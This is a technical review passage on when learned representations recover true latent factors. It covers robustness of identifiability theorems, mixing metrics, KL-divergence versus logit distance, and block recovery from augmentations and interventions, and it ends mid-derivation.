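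The leaks also affected estimates of causal effects. When Yao and colleagues used the unit to correct for Z₁ while estimating the effect of one observed variable on another, the error rose and fell with T-MEX. They found a similar link in real data, using 2,400 classifiers that detected grooming in videos of ants, some of them treated. They tested whether each classifier's output still depended on the treatment once the true behaviour was known. Among classifiers with more than 80 per cent accuracy, those that showed this dependence had significantly larger errors in the estimated treatment effect (p = 0.0047).

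By the formula above, mixed units such as aZ₂ + bZ₃ and cZ₂ + dZ₃ get an MCC of 1 only in the limit of perfectly correlated factors. Yao and colleagues omit this condition when they argue for T-MEX, and so overstate the case against MCC.

T-MEX has a different weakness. It counts leaks without measuring their size. If a unit is exactly z₂ + εz₃, then once z₂ is known, all remaining variation in the unit comes from z₃. A leak of 0.001 is therefore as detectable as a leak of 1, and both add one to the score. Noise in the unit makes small leaks harder to detect, but the score then depends on the noise level and sample size as well as on the encoder. A T-MEX of 2 may mean two tiny leaks or two large ones, so it needs to be paired with a measure of leak size, such as the coefficients from a regression of each unit on all the factors.

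High factor correlation is also a problem for this test, though less so than for MCC. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the unit's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With independent factors, the correlation between the unit and z₃ with z₂ held fixed is 0.71. At ρ = 0.99 it is 0.14, because z₃ hardly varies once z₂ is fixed, so detecting the leak takes far more data. With a small sample, a mixed encoder then looks clean, as it does under MCC, but here more data can correct the mistake.

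Tests of conditional independence have limits. Yao and colleagues cite a theorem that, for continuous variables, no such test can both control its false alarms and detect every kind of dependence. The test they use detects only changes in an average, and it works only if a regression can learn those averages quickly enough. With 100 units and 100 factors there are 10,000 tests, and correcting for that many makes each test less sensitive. The tests also cannot separate factors that determine one another exactly. In the circuit with all four quantities on the list, fixing the current and the resistance also fixes the voltage, so no amount of data can show whether a unit responds to voltage alone.

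## Does a slight violation of a theorem's assumptions cause only slight mixing?

Identifiability theorems rest on exact assumptions that real data and trained models meet only approximately. Sensors are never perfectly linear, for example, and no trained model reproduces the data distribution exactly. The theorems would have little practical value if tiny violations could thoroughly mix separated units. How much mixing a small violation causes depends on which assumption fails. If a generating map assumed to be linear is slightly nonlinear, the learned variables usually mix only slightly. But two models that make almost identical predictions can in theory have representations with no linear relation to each other.

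### A slightly bent linear map

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, study generating maps that are linear apart from a small bend:

$$x = Az+\eta\,b(z).$$

Here A is an invertible matrix, b is a nonlinear function of fixed size, and η sets the strength of the bend. The factors are independent and non-Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The bend is uncorrelated with the factors. This is not a real restriction, because any correlated part could be moved into A.

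The circuit from the first section has this form. Let T and I stand for the deviations of temperature and current from their averages, each divided by its typical variation. For the copper resistor, the voltage is then proportional to (1 + 0.2I)(1 + 0.04T). After subtracting the average and rescaling, the voltmeter reading is

$$I+0.2\,T+0.04\,IT.$$

The product IT is the bend, with η = 0.04. The thermometer simply reads T.

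Suppose first that there is no bend. Linear independent component analysis (ICA), the standard method for this case, starts by whitening the sensor readings: it recombines them until they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Only an unknown rotation then separates them from the factors. To find it, the method projects the whitened data onto different directions and averages a contrast function of the result, such as its fourth power. For two factors with the same excess kurtosis k (a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian), a projection at an angle θ from the first factor has an average fourth power of

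$$3+k\,(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta).$$

Laplace factors have k = 3, so the average is 6 when the direction matches either factor and 4.5 halfway between them. An algorithm can therefore find the factors by searching for the directions where the average is highest. When k is negative, as with uniform factors, it searches for the directions where the average is lowest. For Gaussian factors, k is 0 and the average is the same in every direction, which is the rotation problem again.

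A bend tilts this curve slightly. At the old peak the slope is now of order η instead of zero, and the peak moves by the slope divided by the curvature, which is 4k. The new direction is therefore off by an amount proportional to η and inversely proportional to k. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove this for any number of factors and a wide range of contrast functions G, as long as η stays below some limit. In the general version, the quantity

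$$\alpha_i=\text{E}\,[\,z_i\,G'(z_i)-G''(z_i)\,]$$

takes over the role of k. It is zero for a Gaussian factor, and the theorem requires it to be nonzero for every factor.

For the circuit and the fourth-power contrast, their formula gives the current unit a temperature leak of 3ηs/k, where s and k are the skewness and excess kurtosis of the current. If the current varies symmetrically, s is 0 and the leak vanishes to first order, although the unit still contains the product 0.04IT. If the current has an exponential distribution (s = 2, k = 6), the leak is 0.04. If it has a gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.4, which looks almost like a bell curve, k is only 0.24 and the formula gives a leak of 0.2, so ICA would do no better than the raw voltmeter. The first-order formula somewhat overstates this last leak. With uniformly distributed temperatures, the contrast's exact peak is at a leak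 of about 0.16. The bend is equally slight in all three cases, so the amount of mixing depends heavily on how far the factors are from Gaussian.

To get from leaks to MCC, consider what each recovered unit contains: its intended factor, a linear leak of relative size c₂ from all the other factors together, and a nonlinear residue of relative size c₃. Both sizes are of order η. For independent factors, Buchholz and Schölkopf show that

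$$\text{MCC}\;\ge\;1-\tfrac12c_2^2-\tfrac12c_3^2,$$

so MCC is at least 1 − Cη² for some constant C. The square comes from the score and not from the mixing. Halving the bend halves the leak, even though it cuts the shortfall in MCC to a quarter.

The theorem also has a version for dependent factors, in which the bound falls linearly with c₂ and c₃. This apparently much worse outcome is probably an artefact of the proof. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two variables, so a disturbance of relative size x (below 1) can't reduce it below √(1 − x²), whether or not the factors are independent.

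The constant C depends on the number of factors, the matrix A, the contrast function, the tails of the factors and the values α_i. Nobody has computed C or the limit on η for a realistic case. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable peak exists near the true direction, so there may be other peaks, as there may be in ordinary linear ICA.

In a small simulation, Buchholz and Schölkopf drew a million samples from five Laplace factors, mixed them with a random matrix, and added a cubic bend with variance 1, multiplied by values of η between 0.001 and 1. They started the algorithm at the true solution, so the simulation tested whether the right peak stays in place, not whether an algorithm can find it. The errors grew with η roughly as predicted, but from about η = 0.1 the error in the recovered directions was of order 1 (two perpendicular unit vectors differ by 1.4). The linear part of each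 sensor has a variance of about 1, so at η = 0.1 the bend contributes only about 1 per cent of the variance. This is the closest their work comes to a numerical breakdown point for permutation recovery, but the test is harsh because Laplace factors have heavy tails and cubing exaggerates them.

### Maps that hardly stretch

Many generating maps are far from linear, so Buchholz and Schölkopf also consider maps that may curve strongly but hardly stretch anything. A map that preserves distances along the surface, as rolling up a sheet of paper does, is a local isometry. Horan, Richardson and Weiss showed in 2021 that if the generating map is a local isometry and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the factors can be recoverable up to their order and sign. This is because any two solutions differ by a local isometry from the factor space to itself, which can only be a rotation or reflection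 plus a shift, and linear ICA then determines the rotation.

To relax this, one needs a measure of how far a map is from being a local isometry. At every point z, the derivative Dg(z) is a matrix that describes how the generating map g turns and stretches a small neighbourhood. Buchholz and Schölkopf take the distance from this matrix to the nearest rotation, do the same for its inverse, and accumulate both over the range Ω of the factors:

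$$\Theta_p^p=\int_\Omega \text{dist}\bigl(Dg(z),\text{SO}(d)\bigr)^p+\text{dist}\bigl(Dg(z)^{-1},\text{SO}(d)\bigr)^p\,dz.$$

SO(d) is the set of rotations in d dimensions, and p is a fixed exponent greater than 1. If the matrix stretches space by factors σ₁ to σ_d along perpendicular directions, its distance from a rotation is √Σ(σ_i − 1)². A map that stretches one direction by 10 per cent and leaves the others alone has a distance of 0.1. (This formula is for equal numbers of sensors and factors. With more sensors, the definition compares the derivative with rotations into the surface on which the data lie.)

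The key step is a rigidity theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials. Suppose a map from the factor space to itself is close to some rotation near every point. Then the map must be close to the same rotation everywhere, with an error of at most a constant times the accumulated distance from the local rotations. The rotation therefore cannot drift from place to place, twisting the whole map while leaving every small patch nearly undistorted.

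We can see why from a swirl, a map that rotates two Gaussian factors around the centre by an angle that depends on the radius. The distribution stays exactly the same, because each ring only turns within itself, yet the new coordinates mix the factors by different amounts at different radii. Neighbouring rings also slide past each other, which stretches small distances. In Buchholz and Schölkopf's example, the turn reaches about 105 degrees and the stretching is more than tenfold in places. Θ is therefore large for this map, even though the swirl can't be detected from the data.

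The full procedure has two stages. Among all representations that reproduce the data distribution, choose the one that distorts distances least. By the rigidity theorem, it differs from the true factors only by a rotation and a small bend. That is the situation of the previous subsection, so linear ICA finishes the job, and for small enough Θ

$$\text{MCC}\;\ge\;1-C\,\Theta_p^2.$$

This guarantee is narrower than ordinary identifiability because it covers only the least distorting representation. Others that fit equally well may be arbitrarily mixed. Finding that representation is a non-convex optimisation problem that is difficult to solve in practice. The theorem also requires the factors to have a connected range and a density that doesn't fall to zero inside it.

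Once Θ exceeds 1/√C, the right-hand side is negative and the bound guarantees nothing. Since C is unknown, we can't calculate this threshold, and recovery may still succeed beyond it. A positive bound can also be uninformative, because four evenly mixed factors can still score 0.5.

A small Θ is plausible when there are many sensors and their responses resemble random functions. For d factors and D sensors whose responses are random smooth functions with the right scaling, Buchholz and Schölkopf show that the expected squared distance from a rotation is at most (d² + d)/D. For four factors, this bound is 0.2 with 100 sensors and 0.002 with 10,000. The map from factors to sensors therefore tends towards a local isometry as the number of sensors grows. Pixels in a photograph may not resemble random functions, because they respond to position and colour in very structured ways.

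When there are more sensors than factors, the theorem also assumes that the learner knows exactly which surface in sensor space the data lie on. John Nash proved that finely crumpled local isometries can come arbitrarily close to any such surface. A learner with noisy or limited data would therefore also have to penalise crumpling, for instance through higher derivatives, and nobody has yet extended the guarantee to that case.

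### Other rates and other kinds of recovery

The bounds above concern average errors. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, bound the error at practically every input, and the rate is less forgiving. They consider networks that produce the same outputs and ask how much an inner layer can differ between them. Suppose the later layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. The inner layers then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

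$$c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2},$$

where c and Δ don't depend on the network. The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1. Reducing the distortion a hundredfold therefore improves the guarantee only about tenfold, whereas the average error in the theorem of Buchholz and Schölkopf shrinks in proportion to the distortion.

Nelson and colleagues then show that whitening and ICA can remove the remaining rotation. If the error before this step is e, the error afterwards is at most Ke + K′e², and only the order and signs of the units remain undetermined. But this result concerns agreement between training runs, which they call statistical identifiability, and different runs can learn the same mixture of the true factors. To recover the factors themselves, which they call structural identifiability, they need perfect reconstruction and a generating map that hardly distorts distances.

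For linear recovery, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) contains a bound without hidden constants. LeJEPA trains an encoder on pairs of related observations. One part of its loss pulls the two outputs of a pair together, and a regulariser keeps the outputs uncorrelated and their variances at 1. Suppose all factors are Gaussian and each has a correlation of c between the two members of a pair. (This c has nothing to do with ρ, the correlation between different factors.) A linear function of the factors keeps the correlation c, but a purely nonlinear one keeps at most c². Nonlinear outputs are therefore harder to match, and every unit of nonlinear variance costs at least 2c(1 − c) in extra loss. If training ends at a loss that exceeds the minimum by δ, the nonlinear variance is at most

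$$D=\frac{\delta}{2c(1-c)}.$$

The total squared difference between the learned units and the best rotation of the factors is then at most D + (ω + D)², where ω measures how far the outputs are from perfect whitening. D is twice δ for c = 0.5 and about 50 times δ for c = 0.99, so pairs of nearly identical observations give a much weaker guarantee. Recovery up to a rotation degrades gradually here, but every unit may still mix all the factors, and ICA can't separate them afterwards because they are Gaussian.

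### Theorems that hold exactly but not approximately

Not every identifiability theorem has an approximate version. Buchholz and Schölkopf describe a general way that an approximate version can fail. Suppose a theorem guarantees recovery whenever the generating map belongs to some class, and members of that class can approximate every continuous map arbitrarily well. Continuous maps in general allow false solutions, such as the swirl. The false solution lies outside the class, but members of the class lie arbitrarily close to it. If one of those members generated the data, the theorem applies, and infinite data would be enough to recover the true factors. Yet those data are almost indistinguishable from data with a completely different explanation.

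Piecewise-linear maps and polynomials are both such classes. Identifiability theorems have been proven for both, and Wu's theorem about Gaussian mixtures also assumes piecewise-linear maps. Every continuous map has distance zero from each of these classes, so no bound like 1 − CΘ² is possible and a "slight violation" has no meaning.

Buchholz and Schölkopf trained a small neural network to approximate the swirl on two Gaussian factors, until its mean squared error fell below 0.001. The network used ReLU activations, which make it piecewise linear, so by an existing theorem the factors are identifiable from its output up to a linear map. They then trained a variational autoencoder on this output, starting its generating map at the true one and its encoder at the inverse, with the encoding noise set close to zero. Training still moved the autoencoder away from the true solution to a simple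 rotation of the data, which fits almost as well.

This is one two-dimensional example, and the researchers deliberately chose a convoluted true map. The autoencoder failed because it is biased toward simple maps, which would have helped if the true map had been simple. Still, the example shows that the theorem did not determine the outcome, because the difference in fit between the true and false solutions was too small to outweigh the training method's biases.

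### Similar predictions from unrelated representations

A trained model only approximates the data distribution, and there are different ways to measure how close it comes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the other is correct. Minimising a language model's standard training loss also minimises its KL divergence from the data.

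Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that end in a softmax layer, which include language models and standard image classifiers. Such a model turns an input x into a vector f(x), the embedding, and has one unembedding vector v_y for every possible output y, such as a word fragment. The probability of y is

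$$p(y\,|\,x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot v_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot v_{y'})}.$$

If two models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this conclusion can fail completely when the probabilities are almost the same.

Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, the unembeddings of five labels lie on a circle centered at the origin, and each input's embedding points closest to the unembedding of its own label. In the second model, the labels' positions are shuffled, and each input's embedding moves with its label, staying at the same angle from it. If the order around the circle changes from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, no linear map takes the first arrangement to the second, because an invertible linear map of the plane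 can only preserve or reverse the order of directions around the circle.

The two models have the same first choices but different second choices, since each label has new neighbours. Now make all the unembeddings longer. The probability of any other label, relative to the first choice, is exp(−ℓmΔ), where ℓ is the length of the unembeddings, m is the length of the embedding, and Δ is the gap between the two cosines. It shrinks exponentially as ℓ grows, so both models become almost certain of their first choice. Their disagreement about the rest hardly affects the KL divergence any more, although the embeddings haven't moved. Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs:

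| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The mean canonical correlation is 1 when a linear map turns one representation into the other, and near 0 when they have no linear relation. It stays near 0 while the KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude. If both representations were invertible linear mixtures of the same true factors, each would be a linear map of the other and the correlation would be 1. At least one model in every pair must therefore fail to recover the factors even up to a linear map, and this failure can't be detected from the KL divergence.

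The last column shows the distance that Nielsen and colleagues propose instead. For each label, it takes the two models' log-probabilities relative to a reference label, scales them to the same spread, and measures how much their difference varies across inputs. A second part does the same with labels and inputs swapped. The logarithms are unweighted, so a change from one in a million to one in a billion counts as much as a change from 1 in 2 to 1 in 2,000. A small distance does imply similar representations. If the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity, scored from 0 to 1, is at most 2M times the distance.

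The bound is informative only at distances below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 in two dimensions but about 0.0001 in 4,096. It is also loose. In an experiment that added noise to two-dimensional embeddings, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1 at a distance of 0.25, where the bound allows values up to 1.

To see whether ordinary training produces anything similar, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers had two-dimensional embeddings and differed only in their random seed. Some classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, were neighbours in every model. Other classes had different neighbours in different models. Aeroplanes were next to birds in five of the ten models, but in four others frogs came between them. In one pair of models, trucks lay between cars and ships in the first model and between cars and horses in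 the second. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

This is good evidence that equally accurate models can have different representations. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the two models weren't close in KL divergence either. The divergence was about 1.13, nearly as large as the test loss, and guessing evenly among ten classes would give a loss of only 2.30. Two dimensions are also an extreme restriction. Each class can have only two neighbours around a circle, so some similar classes must end up apart, and which ones can depend on chance. This is less of a problem for a model with hundreds of dimensions.

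A second experiment suggests that wider networks are more consistent. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons on an artificial task, again with two-dimensional embeddings. Each class consisted of a slice of a disc and the opposite slice. They trained 20 seeds for each combination of width and number of classes (4, 6, 10 or 18), and kept the models with more than 90 per cent accuracy. As width increased, the log-likelihood variance distance between models fell on average and varied less, and the representations became more similar. The comparison is not quite even, because the accuracy filter removed more of the narrow networks (with six classes, 16 of 20 survived at width 16 and all 20 at width 256). None of the theorems involve width, so if it helps, it presumably does so by affecting which solutions training tends to find.

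In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, work with a simpler distance. Logits are the scores f(x)·v_y before the softmax turns them into probabilities, and the logit distance is the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits, after centring the unembeddings. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, provided that the logits vary enough in every direction of the representation. The KL divergence can stand in for it only if no probability is ever below some τ > 0. In that case

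$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\;\le\;\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 possible outputs, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of more than 20,000. This is again because the KL divergence gives little weight to rare outputs. If one model gives an output a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, that output adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence, but the log-probabilities differ by 6.9.

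This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's predictions, usually by minimising the KL divergence. In experiments on artificial data and on images, students trained to match the teacher's logits instead of minimising the KL divergence had representations with a closer linear relation to the teacher's, and kept more of the concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. On images of birds with labelled attributes, a student trained on KL divergence lost most of these concepts.

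The theorem shows that we can't infer from a near-optimal loss alone that a model has recovered the representation; we also need assumptions about either the probabilities or how the models were trained. This doesn't prove that separately trained language models have unrelated representations. The constructed pairs come from deliberate shuffling, whereas training on the same data pushes models towards similar arrangements, as in the cats and dogs example.

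### Dependent noise and a spectral gap

Li and colleagues study a case where the violated assumption concerns noise. In their example of a chest X-ray, the factor of interest is the state of the patient's lungs, and the noise is how deeply the patient breathed in. Lung disease affects breathing, and breathing changes several regions of the image at once. These regions therefore remain dependent even when the state of the lungs is known, contrary to what earlier theorems assume.

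Those theorems split an observation into three parts, a, b and c. If the parts are independent given the factors z, then for each value of b one can combine their observed distributions into an operator, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a matrix. The operator's eigenvalues are the probabilities p(b | z), one for each value of z, and its eigenfunctions are the distributions p(a | z). Finding these recovers the factors up to relabelling.

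Dependent noise adds a perturbation to this operator. If P is an upper limit on the size of the perturbation, no eigenvalue moves by more than κP, where κ is a condition number of at least 1. Two eigenvalues can't be confused as long as the gap between them is larger than twice this shift. Li and colleagues therefore prove exact recovery for

$$P\;<\;\frac{\text{smallest gap}}{2\kappa}$$

less a small safety margin. Suppose the lungs can be in three states, which give a certain appearance of region b probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The smallest gap is 0.3, so with κ = 1.5 the perturbation has to stay below 0.1.

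The example has only three states because the condition as written seems impossible to satisfy for any P if the factors vary continuously. Any infinite set of numbers within a limited range contains pairs that are arbitrarily close together, so its smallest gap is zero. The threshold would therefore apply only to factors with finitely many values, although the rest of the theory treats the factors as continuous.

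When the condition fails, an error bound takes over. The distance between the learned representation and the nearest acceptable one is at most

$$\frac{\kappa P+\hat\kappa\hat P}{c_\Theta},$$

where the hats mark the same quantities for the learned model and c_Θ measures how strongly the distribution of b responds to a change in the factors. The bound grows linearly, so doubling both perturbations doubles it. At the threshold, the guarantee jumps from zero error to a positive bound, though the actual error need not jump.

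Recovery counts as "acceptable" here if ẑ = h(z), where h can be any smooth invertible map. Li and colleagues call this subspace identifiability. It is block recovery with all the factors in a single block and the noise outside it. Units that output T + I and T − I satisfy it perfectly, and so does any swirl. The threshold and the error bound therefore limit how much noise gets into the learned units, but not how much the factors mix with one another.

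To separate individual factors, Li and colleagues also assume that the factors are independent and that each has its own sparse pattern of effects on the observations. Their proof relies on exact subspace recovery, so it covers only perturbations below the threshold. On artificial data, their method has the highest MCC of the methods they compare when the exact conditions hold, and the highest R² when perturbations exceed the threshold. They leave the approximate recovery of individual factors to future work.

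## When single factors cannot be separated, which groups still can?

Data can distinguish two factors only if something makes them vary separately. If every change affects both temperature and current or neither, a model can mix them without fitting the data any worse. Often, though, the factors fall into groups that the data can separate, even though the factors within a group stay mixed. This is called block recovery. Which groups can be separated depends on the kind of variation in the data and, in finite samples, on how clearly the groups differ.

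### Pairs that share some factors

Suppose someone records all the sensors on the two circuits, changes the temperature and current of circuit B, and records the sensors again. A learner with many such pairs can look for units that stay the same within every pair. A unit that responds to circuit B will change in some pairs, so the constant units depend only on T_A and I_A. But T_A + I_A stays constant too, just like T_A alone, so the pairs can't separate T_A from I_A.

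This is close to how many image encoders learn. The training procedure crops or recolours a photograph, and the encoder learns to give both versions similar outputs. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call the factors that never change between versions content and the others style. In their main theorem, the encoder g minimises

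$$\text{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(g(x)),$$

where x and x̃ are the two versions and H is the entropy of the outputs, which grows as they spread out. The first term makes the units ignore style. It would also be zero for an encoder that always gives the same output, and the entropy term prevents this. With as many units as content factors, every smooth encoder that minimises the loss outputs an invertible function of the content.

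The content factors may depend on one another and may influence the style, but every style factor must have some chance of changing, because one that never changes becomes part of the content block. The guarantee covers only the content, so if an invertible encoder has further units for the style, those units may still contain content.

In a simulation with five content and five style factors, R² for content was between 0.98 and 1.00. R² for style was 0.07 when the factors were independent and 0.80 when content influenced style. The higher value doesn't necessarily indicate mixing, because content and style were correlated in that case.

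The number of units also matters. With too few, the encoder learned a lower-dimensional mixture of the content, and with too many it encoded style in the spare ones, which raises the entropy.

The same researchers also trained encoders with eight units on rendered images of seven kinds of object. When they made the pairs by changing the true factors directly, the units always predicted the object's class. With ordinary augmentations, the result depended on which ones they used. Small crops alone scored 0.14 for the class, no better than guessing, while small crops with colour distortion scored 1.00. The researchers conclude that this combination isolates the class as the only content. Their results don't quite support this, since the same eight units also predicted the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93. The spotlight was independent of the class, so correlation can't explain that result,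 though spare units may be part of the reason.

### Interventions that hit several factors at once

Factors also merge when an experimenter can only change them together. In *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023) study factors that reach the sensors through a linear map. In each environment, the experimenter holds some factors constant. A held factor has zero variance, but a mixture of a held factor and a free one still varies. The true factors therefore give the smallest number of varying units, and the learner searches for a linear transformation that reaches this minimum.

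Let S be the set of factors that still vary in an environment. The condition for recovering every factor singly is that, for each factor j,

$$\bigcup_{S\,:\,j\notin S} S=\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}.$$

In other words, for any two factors j and k, some environment must hold j fixed while k varies. With three factors, the condition can hold even if no environment ever holds a single factor alone:

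| Factors held in each environment | Condition | Units that reach the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | holds | z₁, z₂ and z₃ |
| {1, 2}, {3} | fails for 1 and 2 | two mixtures of z₁ and z₂, and z₃ |
| {1}, {1, 2}, {3} | fails for 2 | z₁, z₂ + az₁ and z₃ |

The first row is Bing and colleagues' example. Holding factor 1 leaves the sets {3} and {2}, whose union is {2, 3}, and the other two factors work the same way. Their theorem covers only cases where the condition holds, as it does here, but we can work out the other two rows by counting.

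In the second row, a unit made only of z₁ and z₂ varies only in the environment that holds z₃ fixed, and a unit made only of z₃ varies only in the other environment. A unit that combines z₃ with z₁ or z₂ varies in both, so it cannot occur at the minimum. But z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ reach the same minimum as z₁ and z₂, so the factors can be separated only into a block containing z₁ and z₂ and a block containing z₃.

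In the third row, mixing goes only one way. Adding some z₁ to the z₂ unit does not make that unit vary in any more environments, because z₂ already varies wherever z₁ does, so a can take any value. Adding z₂ to the z₁ unit, however, makes the z₁ unit vary in the environment that holds only z₁ fixed.

Holding several factors at a time can also reduce the number of experiments needed. If the experimenter can choose the targets freely, 2⌈log₂ d⌉ environments are enough for d factors. For 1,000 factors, that is 20 environments, whereas single interventions would need 1,000. Fewer can be enough, although Bing and colleagues call this number a minimum. The formula gives four environments for three factors, but their own example needs only three.

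### Soft interventions and mixing with parents

One-way mixing is also typical when interventions change a factor but leave it dependent on its causes. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes soft interventions, which change how a factor depends on its direct causes (its parents), from perfect interventions, which remove that dependence.

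Suppose a thermostat makes the current respond to temperature, so that I = bT + noise. A soft intervention might raise the thermostat's sensitivity from b to b′. The mixed unit u = I + aT equals (b + a)T + noise before the intervention and (b′ + a)T + noise afterwards. Only the coefficient of T changes, just as it does for the true current, so a model that treats u as the true factor explains the intervention equally well. A perfect intervention, which disconnects the thermostat and sets the current at random, exposes the mixture because the true current no longer depends on temperature but u still does.

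Mixing a factor with its parents can also add false arrows to the causal graph. If the current heats a component, a model that uses u in place of I has to subtract aT to get the component's heat right, so it needs an arrow from the temperature to the component that the true graph doesn't have. Squires and colleagues prove that one soft intervention on each factor determines only which factors are upstream of which, while one perfect intervention on each factor determines the whole graph. In the worst case, both results need an intervention on every factor.

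They show what can happen without one in an example with two factors. The parent is Z₂, the child is Z₁ = −Z₂ + noise, and the only intervention changes the variance of Z₂. A rival model has exactly the same covariances in both environments, but its factors are Z₂ and Z₁ + Z₂. These are independent, so the rival model has no causal arrow. Its mixed unit, Z₁ + Z₂, is uncorrelated with Z₂, the factor that contaminates it, and has a correlation of only 0.71 with Z₁.

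### Layers from observation alone

Without interventions, the causal relations may still leave patterns in the observed data. Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, assume that each factor is a nonlinear function of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise, and that the sensors respond linearly to the factors.

Their method starts with factors that have no effect on any other factor, called leaves. A leaf z_i appears in the logarithm of the factors' joint density only through

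$$-\frac{(z_i-f_i(\text{parents}))^2}{2\sigma_i^2},$$

so the second derivative with respect to z_i is the constant −1/σ_i². A factor with children also appears inside their nonlinear functions, which makes its second derivative vary from point to point. The learner looks for directions along which the second derivative is constant, uses them to separate out the leaves, and repeats the search on what remains. Each round yields one layer.

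After the last round, each unit may contain factors from its own layer and from layers further upstream, but none from downstream. If the learner subtracts what it can predict from the upstream units, only the noise that enters at each layer is left, and the layers become separate blocks. The learner still cannot separate the noises within a layer, because they are independent and Gaussian, which brings back the rotation problem.

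Welch and colleagues tested this on four factors with 2,000 samples, using the exact derivatives. In a chain, where each factor causes the next, the method separated all four noises. When the second factor caused both the third and the fourth, the method separated the first two noises but mixed the last two, as the theory predicts.

Estimating the derivatives from data made the results much worse. For the chain, the average correlation with the true noises fell from about 1.0 to between 0.36 and 0.45, and it was no better with 50,000 samples than with 1,000. A rotation that mixes four factors evenly would score 0.5. Each layer of a chain contains a single factor, so block recovery failed too. Recovering blocks requires weaker assumptions about the data than recovering single factors, but it can still fail with a poor estimator.

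### Sparse structure

If few things affect each factor, this sparsity can make up for some of the missing variation. In *Identifying Latent Structures in Data*, Lachapelle (2024) proves that single factors are recoverable if they depend sparsely enough on the factors' past values or on observed variables, such as an agent's actions. When the conditions hold only in part, the true causal graph determines which factors can remain mixed.

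The reasoning is similar to that for the three-factor table. If two actions both affect z₁ and z₂, a unit that mixes the factors needs no extra arrows, so a preference for few arrows doesn't rule it out. If a third action affects only z₂, mixing z₂ into the z₁ unit requires an extra arrow from that action, but mixing z₁ into the z₂ unit still doesn't require one.

The number of environments also limits how large a group can be and still be separated into single factors. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies environments that change the distributions of the factors without holding any of them fixed. Earlier theorems needed 2n + 1 sufficiently different environments to recover n factors individually. If each sensor responds to only some of the factors, the learner can first isolate smaller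 groups, and a group of m factors then needs only 2m + 1 environments. Six environments are therefore enough to separate a group of two factors, but a group of three would need seven and can be recovered only as a block.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines the groups entirely by how the factors act on the observations. Under its strictest criterion, factors in different groups never affect the same sensor. Suppose each of the two circuits has its own thermometer, ammeter and voltmeter. A circuit's temperature and current both affect its voltmeter, but neither affects the other circuit's sensors, so each circuit's factors form one group. The grouping doesn't depend on how the factors are distributed, so even a strong correlation between the two circuits' factors would leave it unchanged.

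Choosing the factors with the fewest connections to sensors doesn't split the blocks further here, because two descriptions of the circuit tie. If the factors are temperature and current, temperature affects the thermometer and the voltmeter, and current affects the ammeter and the voltmeter, which makes four connections. If they are temperature and voltage, there are also four. The ammeter reading is voltage divided by resistance, so temperature affects the thermometer and the ammeter, and voltage affects the voltmeter and the ammeter. Matthes and colleagues have a theorem for factors that share sensors, but it assumes there are no cancellations like the one that removes temperature's effect on the voltmeter here. Both descriptions stay within the same circuit, so the block can still be identified even though the choice of factors inside it is ambiguous.

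### Ties and near-ties

In the cases so far, there was either something to separate two factors or nothing. A theorem about changing variances lets us examine the cases in between. *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies time series that switch between regimes, such as measurements of a machine that alternates between idle and busy. Given the past, the factors in each regime are independent and Gaussian, with variances that depend on the regime.

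Suppose linear recovery has already succeeded, so that the units are Az + b. If the factors have diagonal covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ in two regimes, the units have covariances AΣ₁Aᵀ and AΣ₂Aᵀ. Dividing one by the other gives

$$M=(A\Sigma_2A^{\top})^{-1}(A\Sigma_1A^{\top})=A^{-\top}\Lambda A^{\top},$$

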